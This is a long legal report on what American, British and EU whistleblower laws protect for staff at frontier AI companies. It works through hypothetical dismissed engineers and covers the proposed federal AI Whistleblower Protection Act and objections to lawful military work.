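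The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's rewards for whistleblowers and doubles back pay in retaliation cases. It also applies to private companies, which can defraud investors too. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who tells only her manager about a suspected fraud isn't covered. The SEC's rule against impeding reports, described earlier, also binds private companies.

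Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This applies at private companies too, but it doesn't cover warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees gained protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. The main change is that the law now protects an employee who tells a manager that the company is misleading investors, even if the employee never contacts the SEC. This is important because most whistleblowers report internally first. Anthropic also can't use a clause employees signed when they joined to force a Sarbanes-Oxley claim into private arbitration.

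A listed company also makes many more statements to investors, in its prospectus and in its quarterly and annual reports. If its annual report says that it completes a set of safety tests before every release, and an engineer knows that managers skipped them for the latest model, she could report a possible securities violation, provided the skipped tests would matter to investors. But if the report warns plainly that the model could help criminals attack hospitals, investors know about the danger, and an engineer who thinks the release is reckless probably has nothing to report under securities law. Securities law protects investors' money, and SB 53 applies only to physical harm and property damage. Neither covers a moderate danger to the public that the company has honestly disclosed.

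### New York and Illinois

It is unclear whether New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 gives employees any new protection. Kodama and Chen describe the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed safety frameworks and faster incident reports, and they don't mention any whistleblower provisions in it. Accounts of the Illinois law focus on its yearly audits. Staff would be safer checking the final texts with a lawyer before relying on either law.

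Illinois and New York already have general whistleblower laws that are broader than California's because they cover reports of public dangers. In Illinois, any employee can report an activity that she believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", according to LawAI. New York's law covers dangers to the public, including a risk of significant harm to a single person, and protects contractors as well as employees. An engineer in a company's New York office may therefore have more protection than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same danger.

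### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Two other Republicans and three Democrats joined Senator Chuck Grassley in introducing the bill, and the House has its own version, H.R.3460. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the Senate text known as S.1792, would protect current and former employees and contractors of any employer in commerce, without a threshold for computing power or revenue. They could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art technology, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is either:

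- a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

A worker would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. The test has no minimum number of deaths and no list of causes, so it could cover a chatbot that encourages delusions in vulnerable users. LawAI considers this the bill's most important improvement on existing law.

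Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". The federal law that protects civil servants has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades without that condition. They argue that the extra words would make a whistleblower show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to even a cosmetic fix. The reasonable belief requirement weakens this objection, because she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. The wording could still cause trouble for someone who reports a danger on the day she finds it, before the company has had time to respond.

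The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The trade secrets immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, so a company might argue that an employee acts unlawfully by showing an agency the company's secrets to prove a danger that breaks no law. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

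Gitau and colleagues propose many other amendments. These would matter most to AI staff:

- **Outside evaluators.** The bill protects people whom the employer pays. A researcher at a nonprofit that tests a company's model under an unpaid partnership may fall outside it, so they would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.
- **Equity.** They would count lost equity towards double back pay. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity qualifies, and at Anthropic equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' self-reported pay.
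- **Visas.** Withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because she reported something would count as retaliation. She could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continued.
- **Penalties.** A company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide yearly revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that would be $100 million.
- **Going public with a concern.** The bill would protect disclosure to the press or the public if other channels had failed or the danger was serious and imminent. They concede that this would be new in the United States.

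Sayidali and colleagues, who work with organisations that campaign for whistleblowers, argue that Congress should strengthen the bill before passing it. Their changes would protect reports about state AI laws and people who refuse unlawful orders. Congress may be less willing to accept the large fines and public disclosure they propose than the modest changes to the definitions.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

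### The Great American AI Act and state law

Congress could also protect AI whistleblowers through the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the draft would turn leading state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation into a national standard. Obernolte also sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which deals only with whistleblowers.

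Section 121 of the draft would also bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave generally applicable ones in place, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry. SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply only to frontier AI companies, so a company would have a better argument that the federal law replaces them.

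Federal preemption could affect even California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. If Congress cancelled California's safety duties without creating federal ones, an employee who reported a skipped safety test might no longer be reporting a breach of the law. If Congress replaced those duties with equivalent federal ones, she would keep her protection under section 1102.5. She would also be protected by the AI Whistleblower Protection Act if it passed, because that bill covers breaches of federal but not state law.

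Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly. Supporters can answer that one national standard would protect staff in every state, including those with weak whistleblower laws.

The sponsors have since split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety duties, was introduced in the House on 23 July and proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It isn't clear whether the whistleblower protections survived the split. As of September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November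 and thought a combined bill could reach a vote in December.

### Dangers that break no law

A law that protects only reports of lawbreaking works well in an industry with detailed rules. An airline mechanic who sees a missed inspection can usually name the regulation that was broken. AI has few such rules, and new models can do things that legislators didn't foresee.

In one of LawAI's examples, a company releases a model that it knows can give extremely effective help with making a biological weapon, after a little work to get round the model's safeguards. Before SB 53, a California employee who told the government about this would probably have had no protection unless the release broke some law. SB 53 now protects covered employees in this case, because biological weapons are on its list of causes. In LawAI's other example, the model is very good at helping terrorists build conventional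 explosives, a danger that is not on the list. The company could then lawfully dismiss an employee who reported it, unless the company had also broken its own safety framework or another law.

Each company writes its own safety framework, so a legal standard based on lawbreaking also gives the company some control over what its staff can safely report. An employee can report a missed test if the company promised to test every model for a particular danger, but she has much less to report if it promised only to consider whether testing is appropriate. A company could therefore reduce its staff's protection by making its promises vaguer.

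There are serious arguments against a broader test, including the security risks described earlier. LawAI also warns that if the law protected all disclosures about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee and use the protection as cover for taking the rival's secrets.

Another objection is that researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, and almost any major release may face opposition from someone on the safety team. If any overruled concern could count as a protected report, managers might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had once raised one. Companies would also find it hard to know in advance which complaints the law protects.

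To address the secrecy problem, LawAI would protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle sensitive information. That deals with most of the risk, because the concern is about who receives the information. The disagreement over judgement is harder to settle. "Substantial and specific" excludes vague unease, and an employee must have reasonable grounds, but a court would still have to decide what a reasonable AI researcher could believe about a new model. Illinois already applies a similar test to every employer in the state, which suggests that companies can operate under this uncertainty.

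### One dismissed engineer's claim

Maria, the tester in the earlier example, still believes that her company's published safety report is false, because she remembers a second run without the configuration error that the company blamed. Suppose this happens in California in 2027 and the company is publicly traded. On 12 April she reports the false statement to the Attorney General through a lawyer. On 20 May the company dismisses her, citing missed deadlines. She earned $300,000 a year and loses $600,000 in equity that would have vested over the next two years.

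Maria's report qualifies under both California laws if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to prove that it did. Her memory of the second run helps show reasonable cause, but a copy of the log would be stronger evidence.

**Deadlines and forum.** Maria has several options, each with its own deadline.

| Claim | Where she files it | Last day |
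|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | US Labor Department | 16 November 2027 |
| California retaliation complaint | California Labor Commissioner | 20 May 2028 |
| Section 1102.5 lawsuit | Court, or an arbitrator if her contract requires it | 20 May 2030 |

An employee who faces retaliation has one year to complain to the California Labor Commissioner, according to the office's *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint* (2026). Courts generally allow three years for a lawsuit, and the employee needn't complain to the Commissioner first, according to the law firm Shouse Law Group. SB 53 sets no deadline of its own, so the employee would be wise to act within a year.

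Her Sarbanes-Oxley claim is weak. Her internal report in February was about public safety and didn't mention shareholders, and the Act doesn't protect reports to state officials. If the company had repeated the false statement in its annual report, and she had told the SEC before 20 May, she could also have brought a claim under Dodd-Frank.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give her 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, a limit it borrows from an aviation law, so her last day would be 18 August 2027. The bill allows at least three years for a lawsuit, but she could sue only if she had complained first and the department had reached no final decision within 180 days. She would also have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a danger, since breaking SB 53 doesn't break federal law.

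**Burden of proof.** Under California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (Justia), a dismissed employee must first show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it needn't be the only reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

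Maria can point out that the company dismissed her 38 days after she went to the Attorney General, and that her earlier reviews were good. But she reported anonymously inside the company and through a lawyer outside it, which makes her case harder to prove because the company may deny knowing that she was the source. She could answer that only four people had access to the log that the investigator asked for. Under section 1102.5, it is enough that the company suspected her.

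The company would need strong evidence for its account, such as records of deadlines missed before February and of other testers it dismissed for the same reason. This rule might have helped the safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, but only if she could first show that her warnings about risks to children concerned a breach of law.

Maria may also be able to use a California rule, in force since 2024, that presumes some dismissals within 90 days of a protected act are retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Gitau and colleagues say the rule covers protected activity generally, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) ties it to Labor Code section 98.6 and the state's Equal Pay Act. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, section 98.6 protects people who exercise rights under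 the Labor Code, so Maria's lawyer could argue that it covers her report too.

Maria's most valuable remedy may be a temporary court order under SB 53 requiring the company to take her back while her case continues. To get one, she needs only to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider how her dismissal might frighten other covered employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The company could still dismiss her for unrelated misconduct.

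Suppose Maria gets no such order and finds a similar job after eight months. A successful claim could recover the $200,000 in salary she lost, the penalty of up to $10,000 and her legal fees. It is uncertain whether she could also recover the $600,000 of equity. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages. Under the federal bill she would receive $400,000 in double back pay. If Congress added equity to the calculation and a court counted all of hers, she would receive $1.6 million.

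## What British and European law protects

Britain and the European Union each have a whistleblower law that covers private companies in every industry. British law protects reports of a wide range of wrongdoing and danger. EU law protects reports of breaches of EU rules, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act.

### The British scheme

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* followed a series of scandals and disasters in which staff had often known about serious problems but feared the consequences of speaking out, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). It added a set of protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. A disclosure qualifies if a worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a past, present or likely future case of:

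- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

British law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if it breaks no law and threatens only one person. California's SB 53 covers only dangers above its catastrophic risk threshold. A London engineer who finds that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves could report it as a danger to health, while a colleague in California might first have to identify a law that the chatbot breaks.

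British law can also protect workers who report breaches of foreign law. For example, a Google DeepMind engineer in London can qualify for protection by reporting that the company has broken SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

A disclosure can be protected even if the worker turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. She must disclose information, so an opinion that managers are reckless isn't enough. Until 2013 she also had to act in good faith, which let employers attack her motives. Parliament then dropped that condition and added the public interest test, although a tribunal can still reduce her compensation if she acted in bad faith. Dismissing someone for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, however recently she joined.

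### Employer, regulator and press

The conditions become stricter when a worker goes outside the company.

| Who receives the disclosure | Extra conditions |
|---|---|
| Employer | None |
| Lawyer, while giving legal advice | None |
| A regulator on the official list of "prescribed persons" | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within the regulator's remit |
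| Anyone else, including the press | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, isn't seeking personal gain and acts reasonably. She must also have told her employer or a listed regulator already, or expect retaliation if she does, or expect her employer to hide evidence where no listed regulator covers the subject |
| Anyone else, about an "exceptionally serious" failure | The same conditions on truth, gain and reasonableness, but she needn't have told anyone first |

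Suppose Priya, who works in a company's London office, hears from a colleague that managers released a model without a test promised in the company's safety framework. The test would have measured whether the model could carry out cyberattacks. If she has good reason to believe her colleague, she can tell her manager. To go to a regulator, she must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, so she would be wise to look at the test records first.

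If an employee reports a failure and her manager does nothing, she may be able to go to a newspaper. A tribunal would then consider whether this was reasonable, taking into account how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing and what the company had done about her report.

Priya's main difficulty is finding a regulator to report to. The official list includes bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator, but none of them appears to cover dangerous AI models in general. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would be well placed to understand her report. But unless the government has added it to the list, she would have to meet the same conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper. A tribunal would probably accept more readily that telling the institute was reasonable than that telling a newspaper was.

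### Who the British law leaves out

The Act protects workers, a wider group than employees. Agency staff are included if the agency or the company largely sets their terms. The Act generally leaves out volunteers, job applicants and people who are genuinely self-employed. It also does not protect someone who commits an offence by making the disclosure, such as breaking official secrecy laws.

The Act protects a researcher at an independent evaluator from her own employer, but the AI company probably isn't her employer. If the company responded to her report by ending the evaluator's access to its models, she would probably have no claim against it.

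Critics also complain that the Act doesn't stop other companies from refusing to hire a known whistleblower. This is a serious gap for AI researchers because only a few companies train frontier models.

### Section 43J and gagging clauses

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. It covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, so a company can't pay a departing worker to give up her right to make such disclosures.

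The rest of the term can still be valid. Under a lifelong ban on criticism like Google DeepMind's, a former engineer could report the missing test to the company, but the ban might stop her from calling its culture careless in an interview. Whether Section 43J frees her to speak to a journalist depends partly on whether a tribunal would think that reasonable, and she can't be sure of that in advance.

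Many people may not know that the law voids part of their contract. In a 2010 survey by the charity Public Concern at Work, 23% of respondents knew that whistleblowers had legal protection. Awareness may have risen since.

### The EU Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to infringements of that Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*).

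The Directive covers fewer subjects than British law but more people. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, directors, volunteers, job applicants and former workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it complies with the rule's wording.

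Several of its protections are stronger than their British equivalents:

- **Choice of channel.** She can go straight to the authorities without telling the company first or showing that the allegation is substantially true.
- **Burden of proof.** If she reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good grounds.
- **Secrecy.** She isn't liable for disclosing trade secrets if she reasonably believed that this was necessary to reveal the breach. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime to get the information.
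- **Blacklisting.** Retaliation includes an agreement across an industry not to hire her.

No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't use an arbitration agreement to limit them.

A whistleblower who goes public is protected if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She is also protected if she goes public immediately, provided she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach.

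These protections depend on national laws, which vary in quality, and an employee who sues a private company usually has to rely on those laws. Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, report that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025. A 2024 European Commission review found that several needed to improve their scope and their protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. When they wrote, Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not chosen a regulator to receive reports about AI.

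### Reporting to the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the first in the world dedicated to AI. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out what a person who reports can expect:

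1. She submits her report and any documents in an official EU language, anonymously if she wishes. A secure inbox lets the office ask her questions without learning who she is.
2. The office confirms receipt within seven working days.
3. Within 14 working days, it tells her whether it has the power to handle the case.
4. It gives her feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, three dedicated staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The initiative advised the office on the channel's policies, so it isn't neutral, but it says it cannot verify these safeguards in practice.

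The channel accepts a wider range of reports than the law protects. The initiative quotes the channel's invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer can therefore use it to report a dangerous activity that breaks no rule, but if her employer identifies her, she may have no protection against dismissal.

She also needs to choose the right form, because the office's two other complaint channels both require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. One is for companies that build products on another company's model. The Commission keeps those files for 10 years after closing a case, and the company complained about can gain access to them to defend itself.

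Companies can face much larger fines than under SB 53. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A precise report from an insider could save such a small team a lot of work, but some reports may have to wait.

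### Which staff of American companies have protection

An American company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the AI Act's rules for such models. The Directive doesn't protect all of its staff, because protection depends on where they work and which law governs their contracts, not on their citizenship.

| Place of work | Contract | Protection when reporting a breach of the AI Act |
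|---|---|---|
| Paris | French | The Directive, through French law |
| Paris | Californian | Probably the same |
| San Francisco | French | Probably the same |
| San Francisco | Californian | None under EU law, though she can use the AI Office's channel |
| London | British | British law only |

Koivula and Koch think the EU Whistleblower Directive covers an engineer in Paris with a Californian contract, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative says it protects people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in that position should take legal advice before reporting.

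Most staff in San Francisco have Californian contracts. California's section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law, so it wouldn't protect a report that was only about the AI Act. The initiative notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme might protect an employee who made such a report if the company had also misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure.

An engineer in London can report a breach of the AI Act to her employer under British law. The EU's AI Office doesn't appear to be on Britain's list of regulators, so if she reports to it instead, she would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to disclosures to newspapers.

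### Proposed reforms

The British government is consulting on a ban on non-disclosure agreements in harassment and discrimination cases. CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes* expects the ban to take effect in 2027, but it would do little for someone worried about a dangerous model. Ministers could help AI staff more by adding a suitable body, such as the AI Security Institute, to the list of regulators. They could also extend the definition of a worker to outside evaluators. The Employment Rights Act lets them make both changes by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

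The EU Directive required the Commission to assess by December 2025 how well national laws were working and whether to extend protection to further areas, particularly health and safety at work. For AI staff, it is more urgent to ensure that each country's law covers the AI Act in practice.

### One skipped evaluation under three laws

Suppose Priya has one colleague in Paris and another in San Francisco who also discover that the company released its model without the promised test. Each of the three works under a local contract.

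| | London | Paris | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the missing test counts | A breach of a legal obligation, including a foreign one, or a danger to someone's health or safety | A possible breach of the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models | A breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework |
| Official recipient | No listed regulator clearly covers it | AI Office or national authority | Attorney General |
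| Going to the press | Protected if reasonable and the other conditions are met | Protected if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if the danger is imminent | Not protected by SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
| Proof after a dismissal | Usually the employer must show its reason, but a recent recruit may have to prove hers | The employer must justify the dismissal | The employee must show that her report contributed; the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway |

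California's law deals most directly with the broken promise. The European Commission's *Recital 114* explains that the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models, in particular before first placing them on the market. If the company ran a thorough set of other tests and skipped only this one, it might have complied with the Act. The Paris engineer would then have a weaker case than her San Francisco colleague Priya, who could rely on the breach of Californian law.

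*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. If the Paris engineer's company breaks a commitment it made in the code, it doesn't automatically break the AI Act, but this could help her show that she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act.

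The result could also change if the company used the model only internally. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the law would protect someone who reports a risk that comes only from internal use. SB 53 requires large companies' frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use, so the San Francisco engineer would be in a better position. Priya could still report a danger to health or safety, because British law doesn't require the company to have released the model.

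If all three were self-employed contractors, only the one in Paris would clearly have protection.

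## Whether the law protects objections to lawful military work

An employee who thinks a lawful military or surveillance contract is wrong usually has no legal protection if her employer dismisses her for saying so. Whistleblower laws cover breaches of law and certain dangers, and a lawful contract may involve neither. American labour law protects joint protest over working conditions, but the government lawyers who enforce it concluded in 2026 that a protest against a customer fell outside it. She has a stronger case if she can point to a suspected crime, a misleading promise or discrimination against staff. British law may also protect her belief itself.

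### Why whistleblower laws rarely help

California's SB 53 leaves out most American military work because its definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that legislators added this exemption by amendment while narrowing the bill.

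The exemption matters most for autonomous weapons. An engineer might fear that the Pentagon will let a model choose and attack targets alone, and that one mistaken strike could kill more than 50 people. Without the exemption, she might have argued that such a strike counted as conduct that would be murder if a person did it, although lawful killing in war isn't murder. The exemption defeats that argument unless the Pentagon's conduct is unlawful.

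SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal government activity doesn't apply to foreign armies, so it wouldn't exclude Google's or Microsoft's work for Israel. Staff who object to that work would still have to show a danger of the kind and scale the law describes, and storing recordings of phone calls doesn't in itself kill anyone or damage property.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it, would help some objectors because it defines danger more broadly. An engineer who thinks a targeting model is too unreliable could probably use it, but the Act would not help one who thinks the model works well and that nobody should build it.

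### Where a lawful contract leaves an opening

A contract can be lawful while a particular use of the model is a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act makes it an offence for officials to carry out electronic surveillance without legal authority. California's section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected breaches of federal statutes, and its wording doesn't require the employer to be the one breaking the law. An engineer with good reason to think that an agency is using her company's model on illegally intercepted calls could therefore report that use to a government agency. If the agency had instead bought location records from a data broker, she might have no breach to report.

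The War Crimes Act similarly makes some violations of the laws of war federal crimes, including the murder of people taking no part in the fighting. She would need information about particular conduct, because a general belief that the military behaves badly wouldn't give her reasonable cause to suspect a crime.

A former Google DeepMind engineer is testing a broader argument in Britain. He says he warned colleagues and managers that Google was failing in a legal obligation to prevent genocide, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports his claim. The Genocide Convention places this duty on states, so Google can argue that it had no such obligation. But under British law his reasonable belief in a breach may be enough.

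An employee with a moral objection may also have a legal one if the company has made misleading promises. If a listed company tells investors that its contracts forbid mass surveillance, an employee who finds a contract that allows it may be able to report securities fraud. On 27 November 2026 a federal judge in California let a comparable claim against Meta go ahead. WhatsApp's former cybersecurity chief says the company retaliated after he accused it of misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). The judge found it plausible that Meta and three executives knew about or suspected his reports, but hasn't decided whether he is right.

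He had to amend his complaint three times to get that far. An employee at an AI company could find it even harder, because companies word their military promises loosely. If a company says that a model "should not be used" for mass surveillance, the statement could be true even if the customer's contract allows that use.

### Protest with colleagues

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States, whether or not they have a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection", as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *NLRB Advice Memo Concludes Noncompete Agreements Do Not Violate the National Labor Relations Act* (2026). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides cases under the Act, and its general counsel decides which complaints to prosecute.

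The Act does not cover independent contractors or supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses her own judgement, on the employer's behalf, to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other staff, or whose recommendations on these matters carry weight. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, after employers argued they needed the loyalty of the people who ran their workforce.

Whether someone is a supervisor depends on their duties, not their job title. The Act may protect a research lead who only gives technical advice but not an engineer who decides her colleagues' assignments. It probably didn't cover the directors and vice presidents who signed Google's April letter, so it wouldn't have stopped Google from dismissing them even if the letter had been about pay.

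Some companies may fall outside the NLRB's authority. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers in 2022 over an open letter about Elon Musk's posts. The NLRB dropped its case against SpaceX in February 2026, after the agency that handles labour disputes at railways and airlines claimed jurisdiction, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. SpaceX now owns xAI, whose staff could also fall outside the NLRB's authority.

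The engineers are also suing under California law. In November an appeals court kept that case out of private arbitration, relying on a federal law about sexual harassment claims. Someone who had objected to a weapons contract couldn't use that law.

### Whether a protest about a customer counts

Employees who act together must also be seeking "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read this phrase broadly enough to cover a union newsletter about the minimum wage and other political questions that affected workers. But it added that the link to workers' interests could become too "attenuated" for the Act to apply.

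In July 2026 NLRB lawyers applied that test to the two employees Microsoft had fired over the October 2024 vigil, in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). Microsoft's security staff had repeatedly told the organisers to move the event to public property nearby. The lawyers advised the regional office to dismiss the complaint because the organisers wanted to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for relief.

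There were two arguments that the vigil did concern working conditions:

- The invitation linked to an online toolkit, which linked to a petition from months earlier. One of the petition's demands was for the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied staff. The lawyers thought this link was too indirect to make working conditions an aim of the vigil itself.
- Microsoft's work for Israel could damage its reputation and profits, and therefore its employees' pay. The lawyers called this too remote. They added that earlier decisions exclude attempts to influence a company's products or general direction, even if those attempts also affect its finances.

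The reply to the pay argument is a bigger problem for AI staff, because most protests against military work are attempts to influence what the company sells and to whom. In April 2026 the Board itself upheld the dismissal of a Korean Resource Center employee who had emailed about one of the centre's projects. It accepted that he had engaged in concerted activity but found that he had not done so for his colleagues' mutual aid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). The language of his emails also counted against him.

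The Microsoft advice doesn't bind the Board, but it shows how the general counsel is likely to treat similar complaints (Decker, 2026). It also leaves room for protests with mixed aims. In a 2024 case about a Home Depot worker who wore a Black Lives Matter slogan on his apron, the Board held that one aim related to working conditions can be enough for a protest to be protected, even if other aims matter more. His display grew out of complaints about racism at his store. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn that decision, according to *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a “Workplace” Protest?* (The National Law Review). *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (Bass, Berry & Sims, 2026) warns employers that the general counsel's position could change with a new administration.

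Staff therefore have a better case if they ask for something that affects their own jobs, such as the right to turn down weapons assignments. The request must be sincere. The Microsoft advice quotes an appeals court's warning that employees can't gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

### Where the Google cases stand

The Board has never ruled on whether Google may dismiss staff for protesting against a customer. It had a chance to do so after Google dismissed several employees in 2019, during staff protests against its cloud business with US immigration authorities. Government lawyers accused Google of firing people for protesting against its work with the border agency (Fortune (2021)). Google denied wrongdoing and said the workers had looked at files they had no right to see. One of the workers settled in July 2021. The rest settled in March 2022 and the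 judge dismissed the case, as Dave and Love reported for Reuters.

The workers whom Google dismissed after the 2024 Nimbus sit-ins complained to the NLRB that April, arguing that the protest concerned their working conditions, according to Claims Journal (2024). The docket for the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed the complaint as open in May 2026, with no ruling. Another complaint, the NLRB's *Google/Alphabet* (2024), challenges Google's workplace rules and was open in June 2026.

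The Google protesters have a stronger argument than the Microsoft organisers in one respect, because some of their signs in Sunnyvale read "end worker retaliation" (Legal Newsline). But those who occupied offices may still have lost the Act's protection, and Google says they made colleagues feel unsafe (HR Dive).

Some of the protesters have made more progress in court with a claim about discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to punish staff for opposing discrimination at work, and the former employees say they were also protesting against the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. Google argued that the protest was too disruptive for the law to protect, but in September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to dismiss the claims, saying that this depended on facts the court had yet to examine.

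Those facts differ between protesters. About ten people in Sunnyvale left the executive floor when security asked them to, while five stayed until the police arrested them. Even if all of them win, the ruling will protect employees who oppose discrimination, but not those who object only to the contract.

### What classified work changes

Most engineers at frontier AI companies have no security clearance, so they can only guess how the military uses a model on a classified network. An engineer with clearance may see evidence of wrongdoing, but she could go to prison for showing it to a journalist. The Espionage Act allows a sentence of up to 10 years for giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, and American courts haven't accepted a public interest defence. Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), got five years and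 three months for leaking a classified report to The Intercept.

An outside evaluator or a private lawyer without clearance isn't entitled to classified information. The trade secrets immunity for confidential talks with a lawyer doesn't change that, so an employee would have to describe her problem to her lawyer without revealing anything classified.

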